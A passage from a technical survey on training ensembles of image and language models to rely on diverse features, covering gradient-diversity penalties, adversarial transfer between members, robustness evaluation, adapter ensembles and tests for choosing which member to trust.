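Suppose the average losses add up to 0.2, $\ell_{\min} = 2$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0$, the bound is 20% for identical gradient directions and 17% for orthogonal ones. With $\beta = 3$, these rise to 80% and 50%. With $\beta = 4$, the bound exceeds 100% even for orthogonal gradients, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires low similarity at every input, but training measures the cosine only at or near the training images.

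Their training method, also called TRS, adds two penalties. One is the absolute value of the cosine between the members' loss gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. The other is the greatest gradient length found in a small neighbourhood of each training image. Penalising this length keeps the members smooth between those images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can inspect the whole ensemble. In a one-step test, the attacker tries a single harmful change to the image, and in a 50-step test, the attacker refines the change repeatedly. DVERGE is an earlier method that trains members to have different weaknesses.

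| Training | One step, changes up to 0.02 | 50 steps, up to 0.01 | 50 steps, up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment loss | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, gradient length at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gives no protection against the 50-step tests. Its 56.1% at 0.02 reflects a weak test, because the ensemble failed on every image at 0.01 and any change within 0.01 is also within 0.02. Controlling the gradient only at the training images helped a little, and controlling it around them helped much more. This matches Heo and colleagues' finding that a right-reasons penalty leaves a network free to change between training examples.

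### Smoother members can share more failures

Smoothness can also make adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, limited how much each layer of a ResNet-18 could amplify any change in its input. Tighter limits made individual networks more robust, but an example that fooled one network was then more likely to fool the others. The researchers suggest that the limits leave networks with fewer ways to differ. They also prove that two such networks must have similar losses on the same adversarial examples, but this would also be true if the examples fooled neither network, so the evidence for higher transfer comes from the experiments.

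This need not contradict the bound of Yang, Li and colleagues, in which smoothness reduces transfer, because the two groups measure transfer differently. Suppose an attack on a rough network fools it on 90 of 100 images, and also fools a second network on 45 of those. With smoother networks, the attack fools the first on 40 images and the second on 32 of those. Yang, Li and colleagues count the share of all images on which the attack fools both networks, which falls from 45% to 32%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only images on which the attack fools the first network, and by that measure transfer rises from 50% to 80%. Yang, Li and colleagues also derive a lower bound on transfer, which rises as models with similar gradients become smoother, so smoothness without diversity can increase shared failures in their theory too.

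To keep the members both smooth and different, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues make corresponding layers orthogonal. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices of the same layer in two members, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the input directions that each matrix stretches most. The penalty for that layer is proportional to

$$\max(0, \|A v_B\| - m) + \max(0, \|B v_A\| - m),$$

so a change that strongly affects one layer should have an effect of at most $m$ on the other. Penalizing more directions per layer improved transfer by less than one percentage point.

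Penalizing only the first layer also worked nearly as well as penalizing all the convolutional layers. That makes sense, because all first layers receive the same pixels, while the channels of later layers have no fixed correspondence between members. It also means that members can have different architectures. The next table shows the results for three ResNet-18 members, tested with examples made against separately trained networks:

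| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 30.3% | 77.2% | 15.2% |
| Limited stretching | 94.7% | 35.2% | 76.6% | 18.9% |
| Limited stretching and orthogonal layers | 94.6% | 36.3% | 76.6% | 20.2% |

Most of the improvement came from limiting the stretching, even though it increased transfer between members. Orthogonal layers mattered more in larger ensembles. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with limited stretching alone, going from three members to nine raised accuracy on adversarial examples only from 26.4% to 27.5%, because the members shared the same weaknesses. With orthogonal layers added, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 45.1%. The method also raised the accuracy of TRS ensembles from 30.8% to 41.5%. When the members had already trained on adversarial examples, however, accuracy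 rose only from 60.1% to 61.7%.

A later thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), describes smoothness as having both benefits and drawbacks. The thesis is mainly about removing the influence of selected training examples from a model. Its proposed method works better when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to one retrained without the selected examples, so transfer is useful there even though it harms ensembles.

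### How the claims fared under stronger tests

A test of this kind can find a harmful change but cannot prove that none exists, so measured accuracy is an upper estimate of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models with a standard set of strong tests. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

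Ensembles trained for diversity have done no better. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that stronger tests designed for each defence broke earlier methods of this type. Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* that even the strongest general-purpose tests considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer. The TRS figures come from tests that predate this finding, so they may be too high.

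Tests that use only transferred examples are especially easy to pass. The gradient alignment loss scored 50.0% in the hardest of its original tests, with changes of up to 0.03. When Yang, Li and colleagues gave the attacker full access, it scored 8.3% with changes a third as large. The networks and training differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Low transfer between individual members is also weak evidence, because an example made against one member isn't designed to fool the others. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that targeting several models together makes transfer much more likely. That caution applies to *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that trains image filters to have different gradients and reports that examples made against one filter rarely fool another.

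One way to avoid overestimating robustness is to prove that no input change below a given size can alter the prediction. *CEAR* (2026) reports certified accuracy for an ensemble that combines diversity with smoother decision boundaries. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robustness, so stronger attacks within the certified size cannot push accuracy below it.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure shared failure across a set of models. For a given image, they look for the smallest number of altered versions that together fool a chosen share of the models, and divide it by the number of models. In a set of 20 with a target of 85%, the score is 0.05 if one version fools 17 models and 0.85 if each version fools only one. Digit classifiers with different architectures and training procedures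 scored higher than classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. When 20 varied classifiers then trained on labels from one shared teacher, far fewer versions were enough. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so a developer who tested each model separately would have missed the change.

### Different failures and different features

Theory gives some support to the idea that models using different features fail on different perturbations. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models relying on different logic are less vulnerable to an attack designed for the best single model. If failures are independent, a majority vote also becomes safer as members are added. An attack that independently fools each of five members with probability 0.2 fools at least three of them with probability of about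 0.06, compared with 0.2 if the members always fail together.

The reverse inference, from transfer results to the features that models use, is much weaker. With the two models that read neighbouring pixels of equal brightness, darkening only the left pixel fools the first model but not the second, so the pair looks diverse in a transfer test even though the two pixels carry the same information. Shared failures don't prove that models rely on the same features either. If a shape model and a sky model both attach a large weight to the same unused corner pixel, a small change to that pixel can fool both, even though they rely on different features in every real photograph.

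The changes in these tests also differ greatly from the loss of a shortcut. Replacing a blue sky with a lawn alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, and real photographs vary in this way, while the CIFAR-10 tests mostly altered each pixel value by a few hundredths. Two members that both rely on the sky to recognise birds could be sensitive to different faint patterns in it. Adversarial examples would then rarely transfer between them, but both would still fail to recognise a bird on a lawn.

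## Applying feature-diversity penalties to large pretrained networks

Most of the experiments so far trained fairly small networks from scratch. Developers today more often adapt a large network, pretrained on a broad collection of images or text, to their task. How much the ensemble members can then differ depends on how much of that network the developers change for each one.

### Heads, adapters and full fine-tuning

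The option that takes the least compute is to freeze the pretrained network and train several small classifiers, called heads, on its output features. The developer can compute these features once and store them. A linear head for two classes on 1,024 features has only 1,025 parameters, so training a dozen heads takes almost no compute. But the heads can only recombine features the frozen network already computes.

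Low-rank adapters (LoRA) cost more and let each member change the network's internal layers slightly. As *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes, member $m$ replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m,$$

where $B_m$ has $r$ columns, $A_m$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and $r = 8$, each member trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. All the members share one stored copy of $W_0$, although each needs its own pass through the network.

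Full fine-tuning gives each member its own copy of every weight. With the Adam optimizer and common precision settings, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes per member, or 560 gigabytes for five members. A frozen copy of the model for training adapters takes about 14 gigabytes. With either method, penalizing input gradients also requires double backpropagation, which takes more compute and memory.

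### Why linear heads need no second derivatives

A linear head computes $g_i(h) = w_i \cdot h + b_i$ from the features $h$. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_h g_i(h) = w_i .$$

The gradient is the weight vector itself, and it is the same for every image. The squared-cosine penalty for two heads becomes

$$\frac{(w_i \cdot w_j)^2}{\|w_i\|^2\,\|w_j\|^2},$$

which training can differentiate directly, without double backpropagation. With several classes, a head has one weight vector per class, and the gradient of its top score depends on the image only through the class it predicts.

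However, heads with orthogonal weights can still give identical outputs. This happens, for example, when two channels always have equal values and each head reads a different one. A penalty detects this duplication if it first projects the weight vectors onto the directions in which the features vary, because the two projections are then the same.

### Why the shared network has to stay frozen

If the heads share a network that is still training, the network can create such duplicates itself. Suppose it starts with one channel for the sky, $s$, and one for the bird's shape, $t$. Two heads that both rely on the sky have parallel gradients, both $(1, 0)$. Training can lower the penalty by moving one head to the shape channel, or by changing the network so that both channels contain $s$. In the second case, the heads can have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a penalty of zero, but still make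 the same prediction for every photograph.

Multiplying the gradients by the features doesn't help, because $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$ are also orthogonal. Teney and colleagues therefore rule out fine-tuning a shared feature extractor with this penalty. The copy would be detectable from the pixel gradients, which are $\nabla_x s$ for both heads and so have a squared cosine of 1. But training with a penalty on pixel gradients once again requires second derivatives through the whole network.

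### Frozen features: collages and tissue images

To check whether frozen features are enough, Teney and colleagues first repeated their collage experiment on feature maps from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary heads still relied on the handwritten digit, and the best head's accuracy on each of the four test sets averaged 62.6%. With the gradient penalty and the on-manifold constraint, the average rose above 85%, against an upper bound of 95.1%. Each test set isolates one tile, so the experiment measured feature use, and the gain shows that the frozen network contained features that ordinary heads ignored. Teney and colleagues write that they do not know why the dot product worked better here than the cosine.

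They then applied the method to Camelyon17, where the task is to recognize tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. The benchmark's creators had trained ten DenseNet-121 networks on it that differed only in their random seed. Teney and colleagues froze one of these networks and trained sets of 12 linear heads on its 1,024 features. The table gives the accuracy of the best head in each set, chosen separately for each hospital and averaged over six runs.

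| Training | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Orthogonal weights | 85.3% | 74.6% |
| Orthogonal weights, on-manifold constraint (autoencoder) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Orthogonal weights, on-manifold constraint (PCA) | 87.8% | 79.0% |
| Orthogonal after projection (autoencoder) | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| Orthogonal after projection (PCA) | 88.4% | 81.6% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and distillation | 88.4% | 82.5% |

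Without a penalty, the 12 heads were almost identical, because fitting a linear head is a convex problem and different starting weights lead to essentially the same solution. The penalty spread the heads' accuracies above and below the ordinary 68.4%. Oracle selection benefits from any such spread, even if the average head is no better. The frozen features therefore allow a much better classifier than ordinary training finds, but a developer still has to identify it.

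The method in the last row adds two steps. First, as on the collages, each head trains further on its own part of the input, here the channels where its gradient is largest. Distillation then trains a new head on the combined channels of the two heads that do best on labelled OOD validation images, and repeats this as long as accuracy rises. The two steps add 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs.

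The 82.5% also comes from one of the most favourable networks. Across all ten pretrained DenseNets, the full method added between 0.9 and 15.1 points to test accuracy, 6.8 on average. Orthogonal weights alone added 2.6 on average and lowered accuracy for one network. Final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%, so the choice of pretrained network mattered at least as much as the penalty. NoisyStudent, an existing method that also learns from unlabelled images, reached 86.7%.

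Unlike the collages, these images have no list of known features to randomize. The experiment measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the best head relied on the shape of cells or was just less sensitive to one hospital's staining.

### Frozen features: questions about photographs

Teney and colleagues also tested visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it. They used yes-or-no questions from a dataset called GQA. An existing object detector supplied 2,048 frozen image features, averaged over the objects in the photograph, and a small network combined them with an average of the question's word vectors. The penalty acted on gradients with respect to the image features. This table shows the results for three members:

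| Training | Best member, all questions | Best member, rare answers | Similarity of image regions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9% | 66.5% | 0.68 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.6% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Gradient penalty and on-manifold constraint | 68.7% | 72.5% | 0.59 |

The last column is the rank correlation between the members' Grad-CAM maps, a direct but rough measure of what the members relied on. The penalty lowered this correlation moderately, so the members still relied on many of the same objects. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points overall and by 6 points on questions whose correct answer is rare, where guessing the usual answer fails. With 16 members, the gain on rare answers was 4.2 points.

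The improvement did not appear on the full dataset, which also includes open-ended questions such as what a bench is standing on. On rare answers, the best of three ordinary members scored 35.6%, while the penalized versions scored between 33.8% and 35.2%. Only one of the four penalized versions had less similar Grad-CAM maps than the ordinary members.

### Orthogonal heads with nearly identical predictions

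*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis et al., 2026) tested whether orthogonal weights make heads behave differently. Sets of 32 linear heads were trained on frozen features from a small image classifier, with and without a penalty on the squared cosine between heads' weights. For linear heads, this is essentially the gradient penalty. It made the weight vectors nearly orthogonal, raising one minus their average absolute cosine from 0.04 to 0.98.

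They compared this with a penalty on what the heads compute. In their alternative, each head first computes a short vector of activations, and the penalty pushes the activations of all $K$ heads towards being uncorrelated:

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\|\tfrac{1}{N} Z^{\top} Z - I\right\|_F^2 .$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the centred activations of all the heads for one of $N$ images, and $D$ is the number of activations per head. The next table compares ten heads of each kind with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Prediction variance, given in thousandths, measures how much the members' predicted probabilities differ on ordinary test images.

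| Ensemble of ten | Variance, CIFAR-10 (five classes) | Variance, MNIST (five digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Heads with uncorrelated activations | 9.3 | 0.90 |
| Separate networks | 22.1 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the separate networks had about 400 times the prediction variance of the orthogonal heads. A frozen network's channels often carry overlapping information, so heads with orthogonal weights can give nearly the same output. In two-layer heads, making the lower layer's weights orthogonal did not change how similar the heads' activations were, because the upper layer could undo the difference.

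More variance did not always improve the detection of unfamiliar images. On the CIFAR-10 features, the uncorrelated heads were worse at it than the orthogonal ones, while on features from stronger networks they were usually better. Detection also collapsed when the penalty was too strong. One likely reason is that the penalty does not condition on the class, so it also penalizes heads for sharing the label information that each needs. Gillis and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, but not which features the heads used.

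### Disagreement on difficult ImageNet images

Penalties on predictions have reached a larger scale than gradient penalties. Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained ensembles on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Each member shares a frozen vision transformer called DeiT-3B and trains its own copy of the last two layers. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that two members give to the class the first one predicts. Their penalty is

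$$-\log\big(p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big).$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.20.

Abe and colleagues found that forcing large classifiers to disagree tends to spoil predictions that were already right. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore give more weight to images that the ensemble gets wrong. An image's weight is the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the batch's average loss. If the average loss is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when all the losses are large, the weights are small.

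The following figures are for the members' averaged predictions. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

| Training | Members | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 38.5% |
| Penalty on all pairs | 5 | 85.1% | 37.6% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Penalty on one random pair per batch | 5 | 85.3% | 42.4% | 48.1% | 40.6% |
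| Penalty on one random pair per batch | 50 | 83.7% | 50.1% | 54.0% | 39.4% |

The gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are substantial, but they nearly disappear when the penalty covers every pair in every batch. Random pairing began as a way to save computation, but Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that it sometimes makes members diverse even without the penalty, so it may account for much of the improvement. Fifty members trained with varied settings and no penalty reached 42.5% on ImageNet-A, so the full method still has a clear advantage over varying the settings alone.

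The advantage also disappears when only a single member is used. With oracle selection among five members, ordinary members with varied settings did slightly better than members trained with any diversity method. The ensemble improved because its members' errors cancelled, and no member stood out as relying on a more robust feature.

An ensemble whose members disagree strongly can still make useless predictions. In the version that best distinguished corrupted images from clean ones, the five members gave five different answers to practically every ordinary image, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%. In 2022, *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* had already concluded that disagreement among ordinary ImageNet-scale networks is not a useful sign of unfamiliar data.

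The ImageNet tests measured accuracy, disagreement and detection. Only a smaller experiment on Waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut, gives evidence about the features members use. The best of four members reached about 83% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 76.5% without the penalty. The method of Lee and colleagues reached 87.2%, but it used additional unlabelled images on which the members could disagree.

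### Averaging the weights of diverse members

Running an ensemble of 50 members takes a lot of compute. If the members start from the same pretrained network, a developer can instead average their weights and run the result as one model. Wortsman and colleagues named this averaged model a model soup in 2022.

For linear heads on frozen features, averaging the weights gives exactly the same logits as averaging the heads' outputs. This is not generally true for networks with hidden layers, where the weights of members that compute the same function can even cancel. Suppose a network has two ReLU units and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Its input and output weights are both $(1, -1)$. Swapping the units changes both to $(-1, 1)$, but the network still computes $x$. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives all zeros, so the averaged network always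 outputs zero. Members that start from the same pretrained weights usually keep their units in the same order, which makes averaging safer, but a strong diversity penalty may work against this.

Rubinstein and colleagues averaged the last two layers of their ensemble members. On ImageNet-R, the average of 5 members scored 46.1% and the average of 50 scored 46.5%, compared with 44.7% for a single model. Averaging the predictions of 50 members gave about 54%, so averaging the layers instead lost most of the ensemble's benefit.

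Averaging also blends features. If one linear head outputs +1 when it detects a bird's shape and −1 otherwise, and another does the same for blue sky, their average outputs 0 for a bird on a lawn. A developer who wanted a model that relies only on shape would no longer have one. Rubinstein and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their averaged models, so we do not know which features those models relied on.

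### Different attention heads in one transformer

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, moved the gradient penalty inside a single network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which combine information from different tokens in parallel. (These are internal components, unlike the classifier heads above.)

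For each attention head, they pass the gradient of the top score backward through that head alone. The result has one vector per token, and adding up the results for all the heads gives the ordinary gradient. If $\hat v_{i,n}$ is the gradient for head $i$ at token $n$, scaled to length 1, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \ne j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat v_{i,n} \cdot \hat v_{j,n}\big)^2 .$$

The researchers tested the method on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the vehicle always determines the label and the digit matches it in 90% of training images. On test images without that match, an ordinary transformer scored 56.9%. Adding the penalty and using only the best attention head raised accuracy to 70.1%, while either step alone gave between 62% and 65%. On Waterbirds, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 83.4% to 83.9%, and combining it with head selection gave 88.0%. The researchers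 used labelled out-of-distribution images to choose the head and the training settings.

To measure feature use, they also checked how well each attention head's predictions matched the digit and the vehicle on images where the two vary independently. Heads trained without the penalty already specialized to some extent, but with it, most predicted the digit or the vehicle and not both. This is good evidence that a gradient penalty can separate recognizable features in a transformer, although the datasets are small and the two features occupy different parts of the image.

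### Adapter ensembles for language models

Most adapter ensembles for language models get their diversity from the training procedure rather than a penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers, where each member has its own adapter and linear output. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses five adapters on a frozen model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with a different rank, learning rate, set of weight matrices to change and random resample of the data. *POETS* (2026) reports that resampling was essential for diverse outputs and that raising the rank from 16 to 256 also increased diversity. These choices can change the members' outputs without making them rely on different features.

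Starting from the same pretrained model limits variety. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this with the members' average loss minus the loss of the ensemble that averages their logits. They call this quantity the spread, and it is the diversity term that Wood and colleagues derived for cross-entropy. In small models that predict text one byte at a time, they let members share the first part of training and then continue separately. The share of the spread lost, compared with fully independent training, was approximately

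$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the shared fraction of training. Members that separate halfway lose about 63% of the spread, even though they can change every weight afterwards. Pairs of adapters did worse. When members separated after 62.5% of training, adapters had only a quarter to a half of the spread of members that updated all their weights. Raising the rank to half the width of the layers still recovered less than half of it.

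Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also added a penalty based on negative correlation learning. It raised the spread at every model size, but it also raised the members' own losses, which largely cancelled the benefit. They call the penalty pointless for this reason. Their experiments measured only loss and spread, so a penalty that made members use different features without changing the ensemble's loss would also look pointless.

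Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, report a more positive result for a penalty on internal representations. They ran parallel copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with separate adapters and took a weighted average of the copies' final representations. The table shows the results for four copies. Similarity is 1 when the copies' representations are the same and 0 when they are orthogonal. The last column is the average relative improvement on tests of hallucination, meaning unsupported or invented statements.

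| Training | Similarity of representations | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| Separate adapters | 0.354 | 2.9% |
| Separate adapters and penalty | 0.153 | 4.9% |
| The same, in attention layers only | 0.411 | 12.8% |

The best version did not have the least similar representations, so where the adapters act seems to matter more than how dissimilar the copies become. The published penalty is also an odd choice because it pushes the matrix of correlations between two copies' units towards the identity matrix. Two identical copies whose units are uncorrelated with one another already have that matrix, so their penalty would be zero. Similarity still fell in the experiments, but the formula does not explain why.

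Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also replaced some of one copy's internal values with another's, and scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. They take this as proof that diversity causes the improvement, but the scores may have fallen because swapping values creates internal states that did not occur in training. They did not test whether the copies relied on different words or facts. Different representations may not be evidence of this, since the representations in Yunis's small language models became less alike while the loss gradients stayed as similar as before.

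### What an input gradient means for text

Unlike pixel values, tokens (words or parts of words) can't change by small amounts, so a language model's input gradient is taken with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that the model converts them into. For $N$ tokens with $D$-dimensional embeddings, this gradient is an $N \times D$ matrix whose rows show how the output would change if each token's embedding moved slightly. Almost all such small moves lead to vectors that belong to no real token. Replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ changes the output by roughly $(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e f$, but this estimate can be poor because $e'$ is far from $e$.

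Members can therefore easily satisfy the penalty while relying on the same word. Suppose the word "terrible" has the embedding $(1, 1)$, and two members that classify film reviews have gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ at that word. The gradients are orthogonal, but replacing the embedding with zeros lowers both outputs by 1, to first order, so both members rely on "terrible" to the same degree.

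A penalty could instead use a single score for each token, $e_n \cdot \nabla_{e_n} f$, and compare the members' lists of scores. Both members then score 1 for "terrible", and the cosine between their lists is 1 if no other word matters. But in reviews that contain both "terrible" and "awful", one member could still rely on the first word and another on the second, which is the equal-pixel problem with synonyms instead of pixels.

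Adapters that leave the embedding table frozen give all members the same input space, so their input gradients can be compared, unlike those of separately pretrained models, whose embeddings are unrelated. A model that generates text has a different input gradient for each token it predicts, so the developer has to choose which predictions to compare. The penalty also needs second derivatives, which the fast attention software common in language-model training often does not support.

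No published experiment seems to have trained the members of a large language model ensemble to have orthogonal input gradients. Nicolicioiu and colleagues leave language to future work. Gillis and colleagues came closest, training linear heads on a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to sort newsgroup posts by topic. The heads had orthogonal weights, so their gradients with respect to the final features were also orthogonal. Their measure of weight diversity rose from 0.21 to 0.91 with no loss of accuracy, and disagreement between the heads became a better sign of unfamiliar topics. They did not examine which words each head relied on.

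## Testing, selecting and combining the members

Changing one feature at a time and seeing which members fail is a more direct test of which features each member uses than measuring accuracy, disagreement or the angle between gradients. Those measures do not show which features a member uses.

### A feature-randomization table

The test needs held-out images and a list of features that a person can name, such as a bird's shape, the sky and the bird's plumage. It has three steps:

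1. For each feature, make a copy of the images in which that feature is random. For the sky, paste each bird or other object onto a background taken from a randomly chosen image.
2. For each feature, make another copy in which that feature still matches the label and all the others on the list are random.
3. Measure every member's accuracy on every copy, and give each member one row in a table.

Each replacement should have values typical of the training data, as in the tests by Shah and colleagues. A member may fail on a grey rectangle only because the training data contains nothing like it. Comparing raw scores as well as accuracy can reveal reliance too weak to change any prediction.

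The numbers in this table are invented. Six members decide whether a photograph shows a bird, and half of the photographs do.

| Member | Unchanged | Shape random | Sky random | Plumage random | Only shape matches | Only sky matches | Only plumage matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 50% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 98% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 96% | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 96% |
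| D | 98% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| E | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| F | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Members A, B and C have specialized, as shown by the diagonals of low scores in the "random" columns and high scores in the "only" columns. D has the same row as B, so it is a second sky model. If all six rows looked like B's, training would have failed, no matter how much the members' gradients differed.

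E takes a majority vote of the three features. Randomizing one feature doesn't lower its accuracy because the other two outvote it, so the "random" columns alone would suggest that E uses none of them. When only one feature matches the label, the vote is wrong only if both of the others indicate the wrong label, which happens a quarter of the time. F relies on an unlisted feature, perhaps a photographer's watermark. The table can rule out the listed features for F, but it can't identify the one F uses.

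Rows from real data can look almost as clean. On the collages, the networks that Teney and colleagues trained to get an upper bound for house numbers scored about 90% on the house-number tile and about 50% on digits and objects. Small differences from 50% mean little, because with 400 images per copy, a guessing member's score has a standard error of 2.5 points. A score of 54% is therefore not evidence that a member uses a feature.

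### Shared errors, attribution maps and the penalty itself

Often nobody can make such copies, because the features overlap in the image or nobody has a list of them. Developers can then check whether members fail on the same images. If two members have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both are wrong on a fraction $p_{12}$ of the images, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} .$$

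If two members are each wrong on 20 of 100 photographs and share 16 of those errors, the correlation between their errors is 0.75. If they share only 4, it is zero. The photographs should come from shifted data, because accurate members make few errors on ordinary data, and those few may be due to blurred or mislabelled images. The shift also has to make the shortcut unreliable. Two models that recognise birds by the sky behind them may make different errors on noisy photographs but the same errors on photographs of birds over lawns.

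A low error correlation does not prove that the features differ. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a two-class model paired with one that gives the opposite answer on every target image. Both use the same features, but exactly one is wrong on each image, so their errors have a correlation of −1. Models that use different features can also have highly correlated errors, for example when a shape model and a plumage model both fail on distant birds.

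Attribution maps can be compared to see whether members use different regions of the input. Teney and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about photographs, using the rank correlation of Grad-CAM scores. This measure misses differences within a region, such as when one member uses a bird's colour and another uses its shape. It can also indicate a difference when two members use the same information from neighbouring places. The BlockMNIST experiments also showed that gradients can be large in uninformative parts of the input.

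The final value of the gradient penalty is weaker evidence than any of these, because training lowers it directly and may have done so without finding a new feature. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the dot-product penalty and trained 16 members on the collages. At 16 × 16 pixels, the best members reached 86.3% on house numbers and 65.9% on clothing. At 32 × 32 pixels, these fell to 49.6% and 52.0%, while accuracy on digits was 99.8%. The larger images showed the harder tiles in more detail, so the features had not become less visible. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of inputs, which probably gave members more ways to separate their gradients while still relying on the digit.

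### What can identify the right member

Validation data that resemble the training data cannot identify the intended feature, and selecting the member with the highest accuracy on them may pick the wrong one. In the invented table, the shape model has the lowest accuracy on unchanged photographs. Teney and colleagues explain that this can easily happen in practice, because shapes are more often ambiguous than a blue background. On the tissue images, they found no correlation between the heads' accuracy on the familiar hospitals and their accuracy on either new hospital.

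The missing information can come from a small labelled sample of the target data. Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the images from the test hospital, fewer than 1,000. The members' accuracy on this sample correlated 99.87% with their accuracy on the test hospital's images. The wide spread in the members' accuracies helps explain this high correlation. A score based on 1,000 images has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, which is small enough to separate members ten points apart but not the best two.

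The sample also has to come from the target distribution, since the best head for the validation hospital was usually not the best for the test hospital. How to select a head without labelled target data remained unsolved.

Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels by choosing which images to label. They score each unlabelled target image $x$ by the total disagreement among members,

$$\sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

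ask a person to label the highest-scoring images, and keep the member that gets the most of them right. A bird on a lawn scores high when one member uses shape and the other uses the sky, and its label favours the shape model at once. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to choose between two members. Most of their other experiments used 16. Labelling images at random is less efficient. If two members disagree on a tenth of the images, 16 random labels will include fewer than two useful ones on average.

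Sixteen labels are much less reliable for choosing from a large set of members. If 96 members guess independently, we would expect one of them to get at least 13 of 16 labels right by luck, which is about as many as a member with 85% accuracy would get. The developer should then label more images, or use the first batch to make a shortlist and a fresh batch to choose from it.

An expert can choose between members by inspecting them, without target labels. Lee and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps of two members for one MNIST-CIFAR training image. One map highlights the digit and the other highlights the vehicle, so a person who knows that the vehicle matters can immediately choose the second member. Existing object outlines could be used to automate the comparison. Inspection is easiest when each feature has its own place in the image, and a developer who relies on it should confirm the choice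 with a randomization test.

Rules of thumb for choosing a member are a last resort. Some language researchers argue that any simple correlation in a dataset is probably spurious, which would favour the member that relies on the more complex feature. Teney and colleagues think such rules may be useful in practice but warn that they depend on the task. For example, preferring shape to colour makes sense for birds but could be wrong for traffic signs.

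### When no member is right

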